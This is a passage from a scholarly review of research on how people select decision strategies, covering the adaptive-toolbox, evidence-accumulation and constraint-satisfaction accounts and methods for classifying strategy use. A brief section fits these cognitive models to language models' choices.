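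Noticing the features takes work too. To simulate Rieskamp and Otto's investment task, Lieder and Griffiths used three features, one of which was the difference between the number of cues favouring each option. Anyone who knows that difference has already done the tallying, and has looked at all the cues that take-the-best would let them ignore. For a method of choosing to take little effort, its features must be easier to notice than the strategies are to use. List length in the sorting task meets this requirement, but the difference in cue counts does not.

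### Which features people notice

According to Lieder and Griffiths, one of the model's main limitations is that the researcher supplies the features. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) classes the theory's features as fully observable, meaning observable to the person choosing a strategy. The researcher still can't see which features that person uses.

According to RCCL, the theory that Lovett and Schunn published in 1999, people construct their first strategies from the features of a problem that stand out most. If all of these strategies do badly, people drop a feature or add another and construct new strategies. They can learn success rates only for strategies they have constructed, which would explain why they sometimes miss an obvious regularity, such as one method working 70% of the time.

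Lovett and Schunn tested this with the Building Sticks Task, in which people add and subtract the lengths of three sticks to match a target. They can start with a stick that is too short and add to it (undershoot), or one that is too long and subtract from it (overshoot). Most people start with the stick closest in length to the target. RCCL predicts that people will stop considering closeness altogether if it proves useless, while rational metareasoning predicts that they will only give it less weight.

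In the 2025 replication, *Task representation and individual differences affect strategy selection and problem-solving performance*, people relied less on closeness after 80 problems in which it was no guide, but they still used it. Their individual scores formed a single cluster around a small positive value, rather than separate clusters for people who had stopped using closeness and people who hadn't. This fits better with people giving closeness less weight than with their ignoring it altogether, though each score came from only ten test problems, so noise could have blurred two groups into one.

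Xie and Moss (2024), in *Comparing Theories that Posit a Role for Task Features in Strategy Selection*, tested the two theories against each other with 259 people. In the first 36 problems, closeness always predicted the right strategy. For one group, it then predicted the wrong strategy on 36 more, for example suggesting overshoot when only undershoot worked. RCCL predicted that this group would stop using closeness. Xie and Moss took metareasoning to predict that the group would change its choices only on problems like the ones it had just seen. Both predictions were wrong, because the group also changed its choices on neutral problems, where neither stick was closer, and still paid some attention to closeness.

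Xie and Moss then reconsidered what metareasoning predicts. They had treated "closer to overshoot" and "closer to undershoot" as two features with separate weights. If closeness is a single feature on a continuous scale, it has one weight, failures on one kind of problem affect the others, and the prediction fits the data better. The theory doesn't determine which version is right. The results count against RCCL, but they support metareasoning only under a definition of the feature that Xie and Moss adopted after seeing the results. To test the theory properly, a researcher would have to fix the features in advance.

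### Estimating a person's own toolbox

The theory also needs a list of strategies. Mohnert, Pachur and Lieder (2019), in *What's in the Adaptive Toolbox and How Do People Choose From It?*, estimated a separate list, or toolbox, for each person. They analyzed 64 people's choices between 276 pairs of gambles, made in two sessions a week apart, and considered 11 candidate strategies. For each person, they started with the strategy that predicted best, added others one at a time, and kept the toolbox that best predicted choices they had held back. The average toolbox had 4.3 strategies. Weighted adding was in 80% of the toolboxes, and minimax, which picks the gamble with the better worst outcome, was in 71%.

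They then compared several models on further choices that they had not used in the fitting.

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Personal toolbox, strategy chosen at random | 65.7% |
| Personal toolbox, predictions learned from features | 68.6% |
| One strategy per person | 69.4% |
| Personal toolbox, exact costs and benefits | 73.3% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 76.9% |

Mohnert and colleagues take the 73.3% as strong support for an adaptive toolbox. But that model uses the actual expected payoff of the gamble each strategy would pick. A person who knew those payoffs would already know which gamble was better and wouldn't need a strategy. The version people could plausibly carry out learns from features, and it did slightly worse than assigning each person a single strategy. That comparison isn't final, because the version's simulated experience consisted of 20,000 random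 gambles, which may be a poor substitute for real life.

Bolenz and Pachur (2024), in *Older adults select different but not simpler strategies than younger adults*, used the same 11 strategies and again assumed exact costs and benefits. They estimated an average of 3.0 strategies for 60 younger adults and 2.8 for 62 older ones, with application error rates of .26 and .27. Choices simulated from the fitted model matched participants' choices only 62% of the time. This figure understates the model's fit because the simulated choices also contained random errors. With an error rate of .26, two sets of choices based on the same strategies would agree about 62% of the time (.74² + .26² ≈ .62). However, the model still counted about one in four of the participants' choices as errors.

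Cumulative prospect theory predicted choices best in both studies. It applies one formula to every gamble, rather than a toolbox of strategies, with adjustable settings for how strongly a person responds to gains, losses and probabilities.

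## Third explanation: one mechanism with adjustable settings

Evidence-accumulation models explain choices between cities or companies with one mechanism whose settings differ from person to person, much as cumulative prospect theory does for gambles. Newell, Collins and Lee (2007), in *Adjusting the Spanner*, compare the mind to one adjustable spanner instead of a box of tools. A wider setting means that a person wants more evidence before deciding. On this view nobody has to choose a strategy, so the regress of choosing how to choose seems to disappear.

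### How a threshold imitates a toolbox

In these models, a person looks at the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid, and keeps a running total of the evidence. Cues that favour option A raise the total and cues that favour option B lower it. The person stops when the total is far enough from zero or the cues run out, then chooses A if the total is positive and B if it is negative.

Newell and colleagues measure evidence in log-odds. A cue with a validity of .90 is right nine times for every time it is wrong, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20, so this cue moves the total by 2.20. Cues with validities of .80, .70 and .65 move it by 1.39, 0.85 and 0.62. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, which is the correct way to combine cues whose errors are independent.

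The table applies this to the two pairs of options from the opening section, with positive totals favouring A. In the first pair, cue 1 favours A and the other three favour B. In the second pair, cues 1 and 2 favour A, cue 3 favours B and cue 4 favours neither.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Total after cue 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Total after cue 2 | 0.81 | 3.58 |
| Total after cue 3 | −0.04 | 2.74 |
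| Total after cue 4 | −0.66 | 2.74 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | A, after one cue | A, after one cue |
| Threshold of 3 | B, after four cues | A, after two cues |
| Threshold of 6 | B, after four cues | A, after four cues |

With a threshold of 0.5, any cue that separates the options ends the search, so the person behaves exactly as if they used take-the-best. A threshold of 6 is higher than any total can reach, so the person looks at every cue and chooses the option with more evidence, as in weighted adding. The answer to the first pair changes from A to B when the threshold rises above 2.20.

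The model also allows for people between these extremes. Someone with a threshold of 3 wants confirmation after seeing cue 1. On the second pair, they find it in cue 2 and stop there. This could explain why some people in Newell and Shanks's experiments kept looking after they had found a deciding cue.

With a high threshold, the mechanism only approximates the weighted adding described in the opening section, because it weights cues by log-odds rather than by validity. Log-odds give strong cues more influence, so cue 1 counts 2.6 times as much as cue 3, compared with 1.3 times by validity. As a result, a person with a high threshold disagrees with take-the-best on 5 of the 120 possible pairs, while weighted adding by validity disagrees with it on 9.

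### Fitting the threshold to people's choices

Lee and Cummins (2004) proposed and tested this model in *Evidence accumulation in decision making*. Their participants learned from feedback to judge a set of real-world items, then answered diagnostic problems without feedback. Each participant mostly gave one kind of answer, either the take-the-best answer or the one based on all the cues, but which kind varied greatly between participants. The model matched 84.5% of the decisions.

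Newell and colleagues used the same 16 items and six cues, but presented the items as women in different clothes who might belong to a secret society. The 47 students practised on 119 pairs for which both strategies give the same answer, so practice favoured neither. They then made 40 choices on five diagnostic pairs, half with written descriptions and half with pictures. Twelve students gave the take-the-best answer at least 80% of the time in both halves, and eight gave the all-cues answer that often. Nine were consistent within each half but switched between halves, and 18 fitted none of these patterns.

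| Model | Choices matched | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses take-the-best | 53% | 191 |
| Everyone uses all the cues | 46% | 207 |
| Each student has a low or a high threshold | 70% | 155 |
| Each student's threshold can differ between words and pictures | 87% | 91 |

The last column gives the minimum description length, which scores a model by how briefly the data can be written down with its help. Recording 20 choices between A and B takes 20 bits, or yes/no digits. If take-the-best predicts 19 of them, one can instead write "take-the-best, except on trial 7", and picking out one trial among 20 takes only about 4.3 bits. Extra settings take bits to state, so they shorten the description only if they remove enough exceptions. Here the most flexible model gave the shortest description, even counting the bits for its extra settings.

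The 87% is less impressive than it looks. Newell and colleagues set each student's threshold to low or high according to the majority of that student's choices, then tested the model on those same choices. A toolbox model in which each student picks one strategy for words and one for pictures would match them equally well. Newell and colleagues reply that the toolbox has trouble explaining differences between people, because the environment is supposed to determine the strategy and everyone had the same environment. But at least one toolbox model, SSL, already allows people to start with different preferences.

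The test pairs were also poor at detecting a high threshold. With the validities that Newell and colleagues list, the log-odds totals of the two options differ by less than 0.05 on four of the five pairs. Someone who added up all the evidence with small errors would choose almost at random on those pairs, so some of the 18 inconsistent students may have been adding up all the evidence.

Newell and Lee (2011), in *The right tool for the job?*, compared the accumulation model with what they call a naive strategy-selection model, in which a person has some probability of using either take-the-best or all the cues on each decision. Across two experiments, each person was again consistent but people differed from each other, and the accumulation model had the shorter description length.

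This comparison is fairer, but the selection model is still easy to beat. If people selected strategies at random with equal probability, only about 1% of them would give the same strategy's answer on at least 16 of 20 diagnostic problems. Consistent behaviour is therefore evidence against random selection, but not against a theory like SSL, which predicts consistency once experience strongly favours one strategy.

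### When people stop looking

A better way to measure a threshold is to watch when people stop looking for information. Hausmann and Läge (2008), in *Sequential evidence accumulation in decision making*, did this with bets on imaginary horse races. The 22 participants could buy tips about which of four horses would win each race, and they saw how many of the last 100 races each tipster had predicted correctly. A tip cost 30 francs and a winning bet earned 300.

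Hausmann and Läge used 51 races to estimate how accurate a tipster had to be for each person to bet after a single tip. They then gave each person 20 new races, ten with a first tipster above that person's threshold and ten with one below it. If people use a threshold, they should stop after one tip in the ten races above it and buy another tip in the ten below. A strict one-reason rule predicts stopping after one tip in all 20 races, and a rule that always requires two reasons predicts buying more in all 20.

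The threshold model did best, and this was a real prediction because Hausmann and Läge had set each threshold before the new races. But a strict one-reason rule is a weak competitor here, because it would make people bet on a tip hardly better than a blind guess.

In *Toolbox or Adjustable Spanner?*, Söllner and Bröder (2016) tested the two theories against each other in three experiments. Participants saw a board with some cues already open and could either decide at once or open more. Söllner and Bröder varied how strongly the open cues favoured one option.

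To see why this separates the theories, suppose cue 1 from the table is open and favours A. Someone using take-the-best should stop, and someone using weighted adding should open the rest, whether or not cue 2 is also open and favours A. Someone with a threshold of 3 should open more cues if only cue 1 is open, because the total is 2.20, but stop if both are open, because the total is then 3.58.

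Anke Söllner's dissertation, *Contrasting frameworks of multi-attribute decision making*, reports that people stopped immediately more often when the open cues gave more evidence. For most participants, a personal threshold described their stopping well, while the stopping rules of the existing strategies did not. These results are some of the best evidence for a single mechanism. A toolbox theorist could add a new strategy, such as "stop when two cues agree", but adding a rule for every level of evidence would in effect create a threshold model.

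### Settling on all the cues at once

Parallel constraint satisfaction is another single-mechanism theory, but it has no threshold for stopping a search. *Modeling option and strategy choices with connectionist networks* (Glöckner and Betsch, 2008) applied it to decisions. The theory assumes that a person takes in all the available cues at once. It represents the problem as a network with a node for each cue and each option. Cues have positive links to the options they support and negative links to the options they count against, and the options have negative links to each other.

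Activation spreads along all the links, in both directions, over many small rounds. On the first pair in the table, cue 1 activates A while the other cues activate B. As B gets ahead, it sends activation back to the cues that support it and weakens cue 1. The rounds end when the network is consistent enough. It has then settled on the most coherent reading of the cues, and the person chooses the option with the highest activation. Glöckner and Betsch think this happens automatically, much as people see a whole object without deliberately assembling its parts.

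In *Multiple-reason decision making based on automatic processing* (2008), Glöckner and Betsch tested how fast people can combine cues. Earlier studies had found that people under time pressure mostly take shortcuts, but many of them used Mouselab, a program that hides each piece of information in a box until the participant opens it with the mouse. Glöckner and Betsch showed all the information openly in one experiment and used Mouselab with various time limits in another. When people didn't have to open boxes, they could make choices extremely quickly that fitted weighted adding. The same was true in a third experiment with more complex problems.

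This changes how the older studies can be interpreted, because someone who had a few seconds and opened only two boxes may have lacked the time to open the others, even though they could have combined all the cues almost at once. Counting mental steps, as Payne and colleagues did in 1986, may therefore overestimate the effort of weighted adding when the cues are in plain view. People do still take shortcuts when they have to search for information, as they often do outside the laboratory.

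Söllner, Bröder and Hilbig (2013), in *Deliberation versus automaticity in decision making*, found that the display matters even without closed boxes. They described cities either in a grid of pluses and minuses or on a map with letters scattered over a grey rectangle. Because the network and weighted adding predicted the same choices, the researchers also used decision times and confidence to classify people. With the grid, behaviour mostly fitted the network. When the display forced people to search, step-by-step strategies fitted better. The network theory, which was meant to replace the toolbox, therefore seems to work only when the information is easy to take in.

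Söllner's dissertation also reports an experiment that gave people valid information that someone using a frugal strategy would ignore. The information changed what they chose, what they looked up and how confident they were. This counts against the strict version of take-the-best and fits either kind of single mechanism, since both the network and the running total can use extra evidence.

Even deliberate thinking may not need a separate mechanism. Horstmann, Ahlgrimm and Glöckner (2009), in *How distinct are intuition and deliberation?*, tracked people's eyes after asking them either to deliberate or to decide intuitively. The average time their eyes rested on one spot did not differ between the two instructions. Similar eye movements could still accompany different calculations, but the instruction alone does not show that people switched to another process.

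### Telling the two views apart

Even if people use a single mechanism, we still need to explain why its settings change. Söllner and colleagues point out that this is much like explaining how people select a strategy. Someone who raises their threshold when mistakes have serious consequences has to learn about those consequences or predict them from the problem. People could therefore still need the learning and prediction described in the previous two sections, but to set thresholds instead of selecting strategies. Söllner and colleagues also suggest treating parallel constraint satisfaction as one more strategy in the toolbox, partly because it does badly when people have to retrieve the cues from memory.

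In two experiments with all the cues in view, *Empirical comparison of the adjustable spanner and the adaptive toolbox models* (2019) found that the toolbox predicted choices better than the spanner did, including choices not used to fit the models. People seemed to switch between using as little information as possible and using all of it.

That result is hard to reconcile with Söllner and Bröder's, but the two studies measured different things. Söllner and Bröder recorded when people stopped opening cues, while participants in the 2019 experiments had nothing to open. Simulations in the 2019 paper also showed that choices alone rarely distinguish the two models, except on a small set of problems where their predictions differ.

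The cue table contains a few such problems. Suppose A has a yes only on cue 1, and B only on cues 3 and 4. The total rises to 2.20 after cue 1, then falls to 1.35 after cue 3 and 0.73 after cue 4. It never favours B, so the accumulation model picks A at every threshold. Tallying picks B by two cues to one, and weighted adding by validity also picks B, by 1.35 to 0.90. A person who reliably picks B can't be using the accumulation model with these log-odds.

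Only 4 of the 120 pairs have this property, and even they don't distinguish the two views if the model can change. A defender of the spanner could suggest that the person overestimates the weaker cues, since an accumulation model with adjustable cue weights can also pick B. A defender of the toolbox could likewise add a strategy. The two views make different predictions if researchers fix the list of strategies in advance and keep each person's threshold constant across problems. Without these limits, the views remain as hard to tell apart as Bröder and Newell found them in 2008.

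Ten years later, Bröder worked on the dispute with two researchers who had modelled adaptive decisions in other ways. In *Some Metatheoretical Reflections on Adaptive Decision Making and the Strategy Selection Problem*, Marewski, Bröder and Glöckner (2018) describe their work as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree do research together. They treat the controversy as resolvable by research, and propose five principles for building models that better predict adaptive behaviour. Better prediction is a sensible aim, because neither "toolbox" nor "spanner" predicts anything until someone specifies the toolbox's strategies or the spanner's settings.

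### Settings in language models

A language model that gives a quick answer, and then a different one when it has more room to reason, may be using the same procedure with a different setting, even if it seems to have changed its mode of thinking. Researchers have begun to investigate this by fitting psychological models to the behaviour of language models.

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses an equation for polite speech. Language models had to choose what someone would say about, for example, a cake they privately rated at one star. The equation scores each possible remark with a weighted sum of how informative it is, how kind it is and how well it conveys the impression the speaker wants to give. Models with reasoning gave more weight to information and less to kindness than models without it. A model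 can therefore become blunter after reasoning through a change in these weights, without a separate procedure for being blunt.

For OpenAI and Google, however, the versions with and without reasoning were different models, such as o4-mini and GPT-4o, so their training could explain the difference. Only Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the same model in both conditions.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tests the same models at different levels of reasoning effort. In each game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others show red 50% of the time. Players press buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then say which button is biased. The 46 people who completed all 100 games were right about 61% of the time, about as often as the best language models. The best possible strategy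 is right 68% of the time.

Guiomar and colleagues fitted the same equation to people and language models. It starts with the correct probability that each button is the biased one, given what the player has seen, and adds settings for how players depart from that probability. The memory setting is zero for players who count all the evidence equally, positive for players who forget early evidence and negative for players who give it more weight than later evidence. The sharpness setting, κ, controls how strongly players' final answers follow the evidence. If memory is perfect and the player has no favourite button, the chance of naming a button is proportional to its probability raised to the power κ. For example, if the probabilities are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, a player names the first button 25% of the time when κ is 0, 60% when κ is 1 and 96% when κ is 3.

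Eight models played with both low and high reasoning effort. Higher effort usually brought the memory setting closer to zero and increased sharpness. With higher effort, models lost 10.9 percentage points less accuracy from using their evidence badly, but only 3.0 points less from choosing the wrong buttons to press. One equation can describe play at both levels, even though an observer might say that the models guessed at low effort and reasoned at high effort. Several settings changed together, however, so the whole effect did not come from one setting alone.

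Guiomar and colleagues also looked at the activations of gpt-oss-20b, a model whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. In one example game, the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and then button A. At high effort, the model's activations moved from the pattern typical of choosing C to the pattern typical of choosing A, and stayed there from round 14 on. At low effort, they stayed close to the pattern for C. The fitted settings had predicted this difference, but the evidence is correlational and comes from a single game.

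Another of their results fits less well with the idea of one mechanism. They trained simple formulas, called probes, to read the model's choices from its activations. The probes worked well at the effort level they were trained on but failed almost completely at the other. The model may use different internal processes at the two levels, or it may use the same process but encode its choices differently.

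The equation predicted new choices better than a baseline based on how often each player made each choice, for every person-based and model-based fit. That doesn't rule out a mixture of strategies. With the probabilities above, a player who guessed blindly in 53% of games and named the most probable button in the rest would name the first button 60% of the time, just like a player with a constant κ of 1. The two players would differ only in how often they named the other three buttons. The first would name each about 13% of the time, while the second would name them 20%, 10% and 10% of the time.

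## Choosing the candidate strategies and the problems that separate them

To find out which strategy a person used, an investigator has to start with a list of candidates. In 2003, Bröder and Schiffer published a procedure that many later studies adopted. The investigator picks problems on which the candidate strategies give different answers, then calculates how likely the person's choices would be under each strategy, allowing for errors in applying it. The investigator then classifies the person as using the strategy that makes their choices most likely.

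### Comparing likelihoods

Suppose someone gives take-the-best's answer on 16 of 20 diagnostic problems. If they always use take-the-best but slip 20% of the time, each matching answer has a probability of .8 and each other answer a probability of .2. The likelihood of the whole sequence is the product of these probabilities:

.8¹⁶ × .2⁴ ≈ .000045

For someone who guesses, every answer has a probability of .5, so the likelihood is .5²⁰, or about .00000095. The choices are about 47 times as likely under take-the-best as under guessing, and almost 17 million times as likely as under weighted adding with the same error rate.

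The figure of 47 slightly overstates the evidence because it assumes a 20% error rate, the rate that fits these choices best, which nobody could have known beforehand. Averaging the likelihood over all error rates from 0 to 50% lowers the ratio to about 21.

One kind of diagnostic problem is usually not enough to separate more than two candidate strategies. *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification* (Moshagen and Hilbig, 2011) shows three types of problem that Bröder and Schiffer used. The last row of the table is an extra strategy that Moshagen and Hilbig made up to test the procedure. A person using this strategy goes through the cues and picks the first option to reach three yeses.

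| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A has a yes on | cues 1, 2, 3 | cue 1 | cues 1, 2, 3 |
| Option B has a yes on | cues 2, 4 | cues 2, 3 | cues 2, 3, 4 |
| Take-the-best | A | A | A |
| Weighted adding | A | B | A |
| Tallying | A | B | guess |
| First to three yeses | A | guess | A |

No single type of problem distinguishes all four strategies, but each strategy produces a different pattern of choices across the three types. Type 1 can't separate the strategies because they all pick A, but problems like it have an important use.

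### Errors that look like a second strategy

The person who matched take-the-best on 16 of 20 problems may not have made any errors. If they used take-the-best on 80% of problems and weighted adding on the other 20%, both flawlessly, the chance of a take-the-best answer on each diagnostic problem is again .8. The likelihood is the same as if they had always used take-the-best with a 20% error rate, and more diagnostic problems of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two explanations.

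Problems on which both strategies prescribe the same answer do help, because someone who switches flawlessly between the strategies never gets these wrong.

| | Take-the-best answers expected on 20 diagnostic problems | Shared answers expected on 20 problems where the strategies agree |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best with 20% errors | 16 | 16 |
| Flawless mixture, 80% take-the-best | 16 | 20 |

Under the flawless mixture, a person is certain to give the shared answer all 20 times. A person with a 20% error rate would do so only 1.2% of the time (.8²⁰), so this result is about 87 times as likely under the mixture.

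People sometimes make mistakes, so a realistic mixture also needs an error rate. The investigator can estimate it from the problems where the strategies agree. If the person makes one error in 20 on those problems, the error rate is about 5%. Giving the take-the-best answer on 16 of the 20 diagnostic problems would then imply that they used take-the-best about 83% of the time (.83 × .95 + .17 × .05 ≈ .80).

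This calculation assumes that people slip equally often on both kinds of problem, which may not be true of someone who blends the strategies. The person in the opening section who always adds up the cues, but gives the best one a weight of 2.30, finds most problems easy and errs mainly when the sums are close. They too would rarely get a problem wrong when both strategies give the same answer.

Comparing choices across different kinds of diagnostic problem can distinguish this blender from someone who alternates between the two strategies. If cues 2, 3 and 4 all oppose cue 1, the blender's sums are 2.30 for the option cue 1 favors and 2.15 for the other, so the choice is nearly a toss-up. If only cues 3 and 4 oppose it, the sums are 2.30 and 1.35, and the blender should almost always follow cue 1. Someone who alternates should follow cue 1 equally often in both cases, because weighted adding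 by validity goes against cue 1 in both.

Some strategies include guessing, which makes errors even harder to recognise. In *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models*, Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2013) reanalysed the answers of 805 children and adolescents who had predicted which way a balance scale would tip. In one candidate rule, a child knows that weight and distance both matter but not how to combine them, so the child often guesses. This rule predicted guessing on 15 of the 25 problems, which made it hard to distinguish from careless use of another rule.

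### How the list changes the result

Bröder and Schiffer's 2006 experiment with three shares shows how much the findings can depend on the list of candidate strategies. Their list contained take-the-best, tallying and three versions of weighted adding. All but take-the-best are compensatory, meaning that weaker cues can together outweigh a stronger one. With this list, they found no switch to take-the-best among the people for whom it became the better strategy halfway through the experiment.

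Rieskamp objected that people were more likely to fit a compensatory strategy simply because there were more of them. He kept only one compensatory strategy, a version of weighted adding in which any two weaker cues outweigh a stronger one. With this shorter list, he classified 65% of these participants as take-the-best users in the second half, the figure given earlier.

Using Rieskamp's list, about 42% of people in this kind of environment were already classified as take-the-best users in the first half. The rise to 65% is therefore only about 23 percentage points, and doesn't mean that 65% of them switched. The list also makes a switch easier to find.

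Both lists can mislead. If the predictions of the five strategies on the longer list were unrelated, someone who guessed on every problem would have an 80% chance of fitting one of the four compensatory strategies best. Compensatory strategies often make the same predictions, so the actual chance is below 80%.

The shorter list can misclassify people who weigh the cues differently. With the validities in the opening section, weighted adding disagrees with take-the-best on nine pairs of options. Someone who adds up log-odds instead, without error, gives take-the-best's answer on four of those nine. If most of the investigator's problems were like those four, this person would look like a slightly careless user of take-the-best. Rieskamp leaves open whether Bröder and Schiffer's participants really used several compensatory strategies or only seemed to because more of them were on the list.

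Sometimes people can't have used any of the strategies on a standard list. *Reconstructing the Bayesian Adaptive Toolbox* (Mistry and Trueblood, 2015) reports a similar experiment in which 34 students had to pay for each piece of information about three stocks. On average, the students bought only 31% of the information, and on about 90% of trials they bought too little to carry out any of the usual strategies.

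Mistry and Trueblood therefore redefined each candidate strategy as a decision rule for whatever cues the person had bought, together with a set of probabilities for buying different combinations of cues. For example, buying the same fact about all three stocks counted towards a non-compensatory strategy, in which a person relies on one strong cue, and buying a different fact about each counted towards a compensatory one. This let them use every trial, but the results depend on how they scored the combinations, and they describe their scoring scheme as only an illustration.

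### Strategy sprawl

An investigator who can add a strategy whenever someone doesn't fit the existing ones will eventually explain everyone's behaviour. Scheibehenne and colleagues call this problem strategy sprawl. *Computational neuroscience across the lifespan* (van den Bos, Bruckner and colleagues, 2017) has a table of remedies, including limiting the list to strategies that earlier research has validated, checking them against other data such as response times, and penalising flexible models.

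Scheibehenne and colleagues use a Bayesian penalty, which comes from averaging the likelihood over everything a model allows. Imagine 80 problems, on 40 of which take-the-best and weighted adding disagree, and a person who flawlessly follows take-the-best throughout. A model with only take-the-best and no errors gives these choices a probability of 1. A toolbox with both strategies can match this if the share of take-the-best is 100%, but it also allows every other share. If all shares *m* from 0 to 1 are equally plausible beforehand, the average probability is

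∫₀¹ m⁴⁰ dm = 1/41

The single strategy is therefore 41 times as likely. Scheibehenne and colleagues, who also had to estimate an error rate, obtained a ratio of 40 in a simulation with 80 choices. They could still recognise real mixtures despite the penalty. When a simulated person made no errors and used one strategy on 64 problems and the other on the remaining 16, the toolbox was 19 times as likely as the single strategy.

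The size of the penalty depends on the range of shares the investigator chooses to average over, based on what seems plausible in advance. If the toolbox allowed only shares of take-the-best between 90% and 100%, the same flawless choices would favour the single strategy by a ratio of only about 4.

Scheibehenne and colleagues then applied the method to the last 48 choices of each participant in one of Rieskamp and Otto's experiments. In the group rewarded for take-the-best, a toolbox of both strategies described 16 of 20 people better than take-the-best alone. In the group rewarded for weighted adding, weighted adding alone described 14 of 20 people better than the toolbox. So even late in the session, most people rewarded for take-the-best still seemed to use weighted adding some of the time.

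Adding tallying to the toolbox mostly made it worse. But this is weak evidence against tallying, because the original experimenters did not choose problems that would detect it, and penalizing larger toolboxes can't make up for that. Even data from someone who tallied flawlessly would have favoured the larger toolbox by only 15 to 1 in one group and 8 to 1 in the other.

A toolbox is easier to test if it specifies when people use each strategy. In another experiment that Scheibehenne and colleagues reanalysed, people used wind speed to predict how fast a wildfire would spread. Fires spread fast in very weak or very strong winds and slowly in moderate winds. For one group, the colour of the display usually indicated which half of this U-shaped curve applied, so people could learn two simple rules, one for each colour, instead of the whole curve.

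Everyone later saw new wind speeds in both colours, and someone with two rules should give different predictions for the same wind speed in different colours. The two-rule account fitted better for eight of the 24 people in this group, but for only one person in a group where the colours meant nothing. Random errors are unlikely to have produced this difference, because they wouldn't depend on colour in one group but not the other.

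### Leaving people unclassified

A comparison can only find the best-fitting strategy on the list, and the one a person actually used may be missing. Moshagen and Hilbig simulated people who picked the first option to reach three yeses, and left this strategy off the list. The standard procedure still assigned about 85% of them to a strategy on the list, roughly half to take-the-best and half to weighted adding.

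The table of problem types shows why. With 30 problems of each type and a 10% error rate, these people depart from take-the-best about 3 times on type 1, 15 times on type 2 and 3 times on type 3. That is 21 errors out of 90, or 23%, which is below Moshagen and Hilbig's 30% cutoff for leaving someone unclassified. Weighted adding has the same number of errors.

But if these were random slips at a constant rate, there should be about 7 on each type. Moshagen and Hilbig therefore recommend testing whether a strategy fits the whole pattern before comparing it with others, and leaving the person unclassified if none fits. In their simulation, this test correctly rejected 95.5% of the three-yeses users, but it also wrongly rejected 6% to 10% of people who had used a strategy on the list.

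The same problem with simple counts appears in real data. When people recognise only one of two cities, they often choose it as the larger more than 80% of the time. This seems to fit the recognition heuristic, a strategy of always choosing the recognised option. But the exceptions are more common when the recognised city is actually the smaller one, so people must be using some other knowledge.

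An "unknown strategy" option of this kind differs from a guessing option, because guessing describes people whose answers have no pattern, while someone with an unlisted strategy may be consistent. Even a person who passes the test may have used an unlisted strategy that gives the same answers as a listed one.

### Using times and confidence as well

Strategies that give the same answers may still differ in how long they take or how confident they leave people. *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically* (Glöckner, 2009) introduced a multiple-measure method that calculates one likelihood for choices, response times and confidence together. For each strategy, researchers have to predict which problems take longer and which leave people more confident, but they don't need to predict exact response times.

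Glöckner and Bröder (2011), in *Processing of recognition information and additional cues*, used this method to study how people combine recognition with other cues. They showed 83 students 120 pairs of American cities and asked which city in each pair was larger. The students saw whether each city was a state capital, whether it had a bishop and whether it had a major university. They recognised only some of the cities.

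The candidates were take-the-best, a version of it that always starts with recognition, and two versions of the parallel constraint satisfaction network from the previous section. Under take-the-best, a decision takes longer when people have to check more cues, and confidence depends on the validity of the deciding cue. Under the network account, a decision takes longer when the network needs more rounds to settle, and confidence depends on the difference in activation between the two options.

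| | Choices alone | Choices, times and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two networks | 63.75% | 77.5% |
| One of the two forms of take-the-best | 32.5% | 22.5% |

The extra measures moved people towards the network, as Glöckner and Bröder had predicted, but the shift was not statistically significant (p = .12). They classified 12 people as users of ordinary take-the-best, but its time predictions helped explain the data of only a quarter of them. The network's time predictions helped explain the data of 61% to 71% of the people they classified as its users. So some of the people who chose as if they used take-the-best probably didn't go through its steps.

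Glöckner and Bröder also checked their list by removing each version of the network in turn. They then classified almost all of that version's users as users of the other version, and the total share of network users stayed above 70%. But the list left out step-by-step weighted adding, and all the information was in plain view, which favours the network. The 77.5% is good evidence against the two shortcuts in this task, but weaker evidence for the network.

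### When no answer is correct

Preferences add another difficulty, because the investigator doesn't know how much weight each person gives each attribute. When people judge which city is larger, the validities at least suggest which cue should come first, but when they choose a candidate to vote for, age may matter most to one voter and experience to another.

*Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* (Banavar and Bansak, 2026) deals with this in conjoint experiments, which political scientists use to study preferences. People choose between two profiles, such as two Senate candidates, that differ in several attributes. From a person's 30 choices on each of three topics, the paper's model estimates how much each attribute matters to the person, which version of it the person prefers, and whether the person used weighted adding, tallying, take-the-best or guessing.

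Take-the-best was the most common classification. In the first experiment, with 1,964 people, its average share was 53.7% when the two profiles differed on every attribute and 44.6% when they were the same on some. Most people also received different classifications on different topics (immigrants, candidates and climate policies).

But since the weights are unknown, take-the-best and weighted adding can be impossible to tell apart. If someone gives six attributes weights of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, so weighted adding always gives the same choice as take-the-best. The model classifies such a person as a take-the-best user, so Banavar and Bansak base their strongest claims on people's choices rather than their mental processes.

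Response times give some support to the classifications. The take-the-best group was fastest, followed by the tallying group and then the weighted adding group. Only the take-the-best group slowed down when profiles shared attributes, which fits the strategy because its users would have to look further whenever their main attribute was the same in both profiles. But someone who adds up everything and cares mostly about one attribute might also slow down when that attribute is shared, because the remaining difference between the profiles is smaller.

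The guessing category did not work well. When Banavar and Bansak simulated people who chose by flipping a coin, the model classified most of them as tallying. One reason may be that tallying often ends in a tie. If two profiles differ on six attributes, and each difference is equally likely to favour either profile, they tie three to three in 31% of cases, and someone who tallies then has to guess. So some of the people in the tallying group were probably not using any strategy.

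### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

A person may choose a good strategy and then carry it out badly, and a single error rate doesn't separate errors in choosing a strategy from errors in carrying it out. Van den Bos and colleagues suggest comparing people who choose their own strategy with people who are assigned one. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) makes a similar comparison with six language models.

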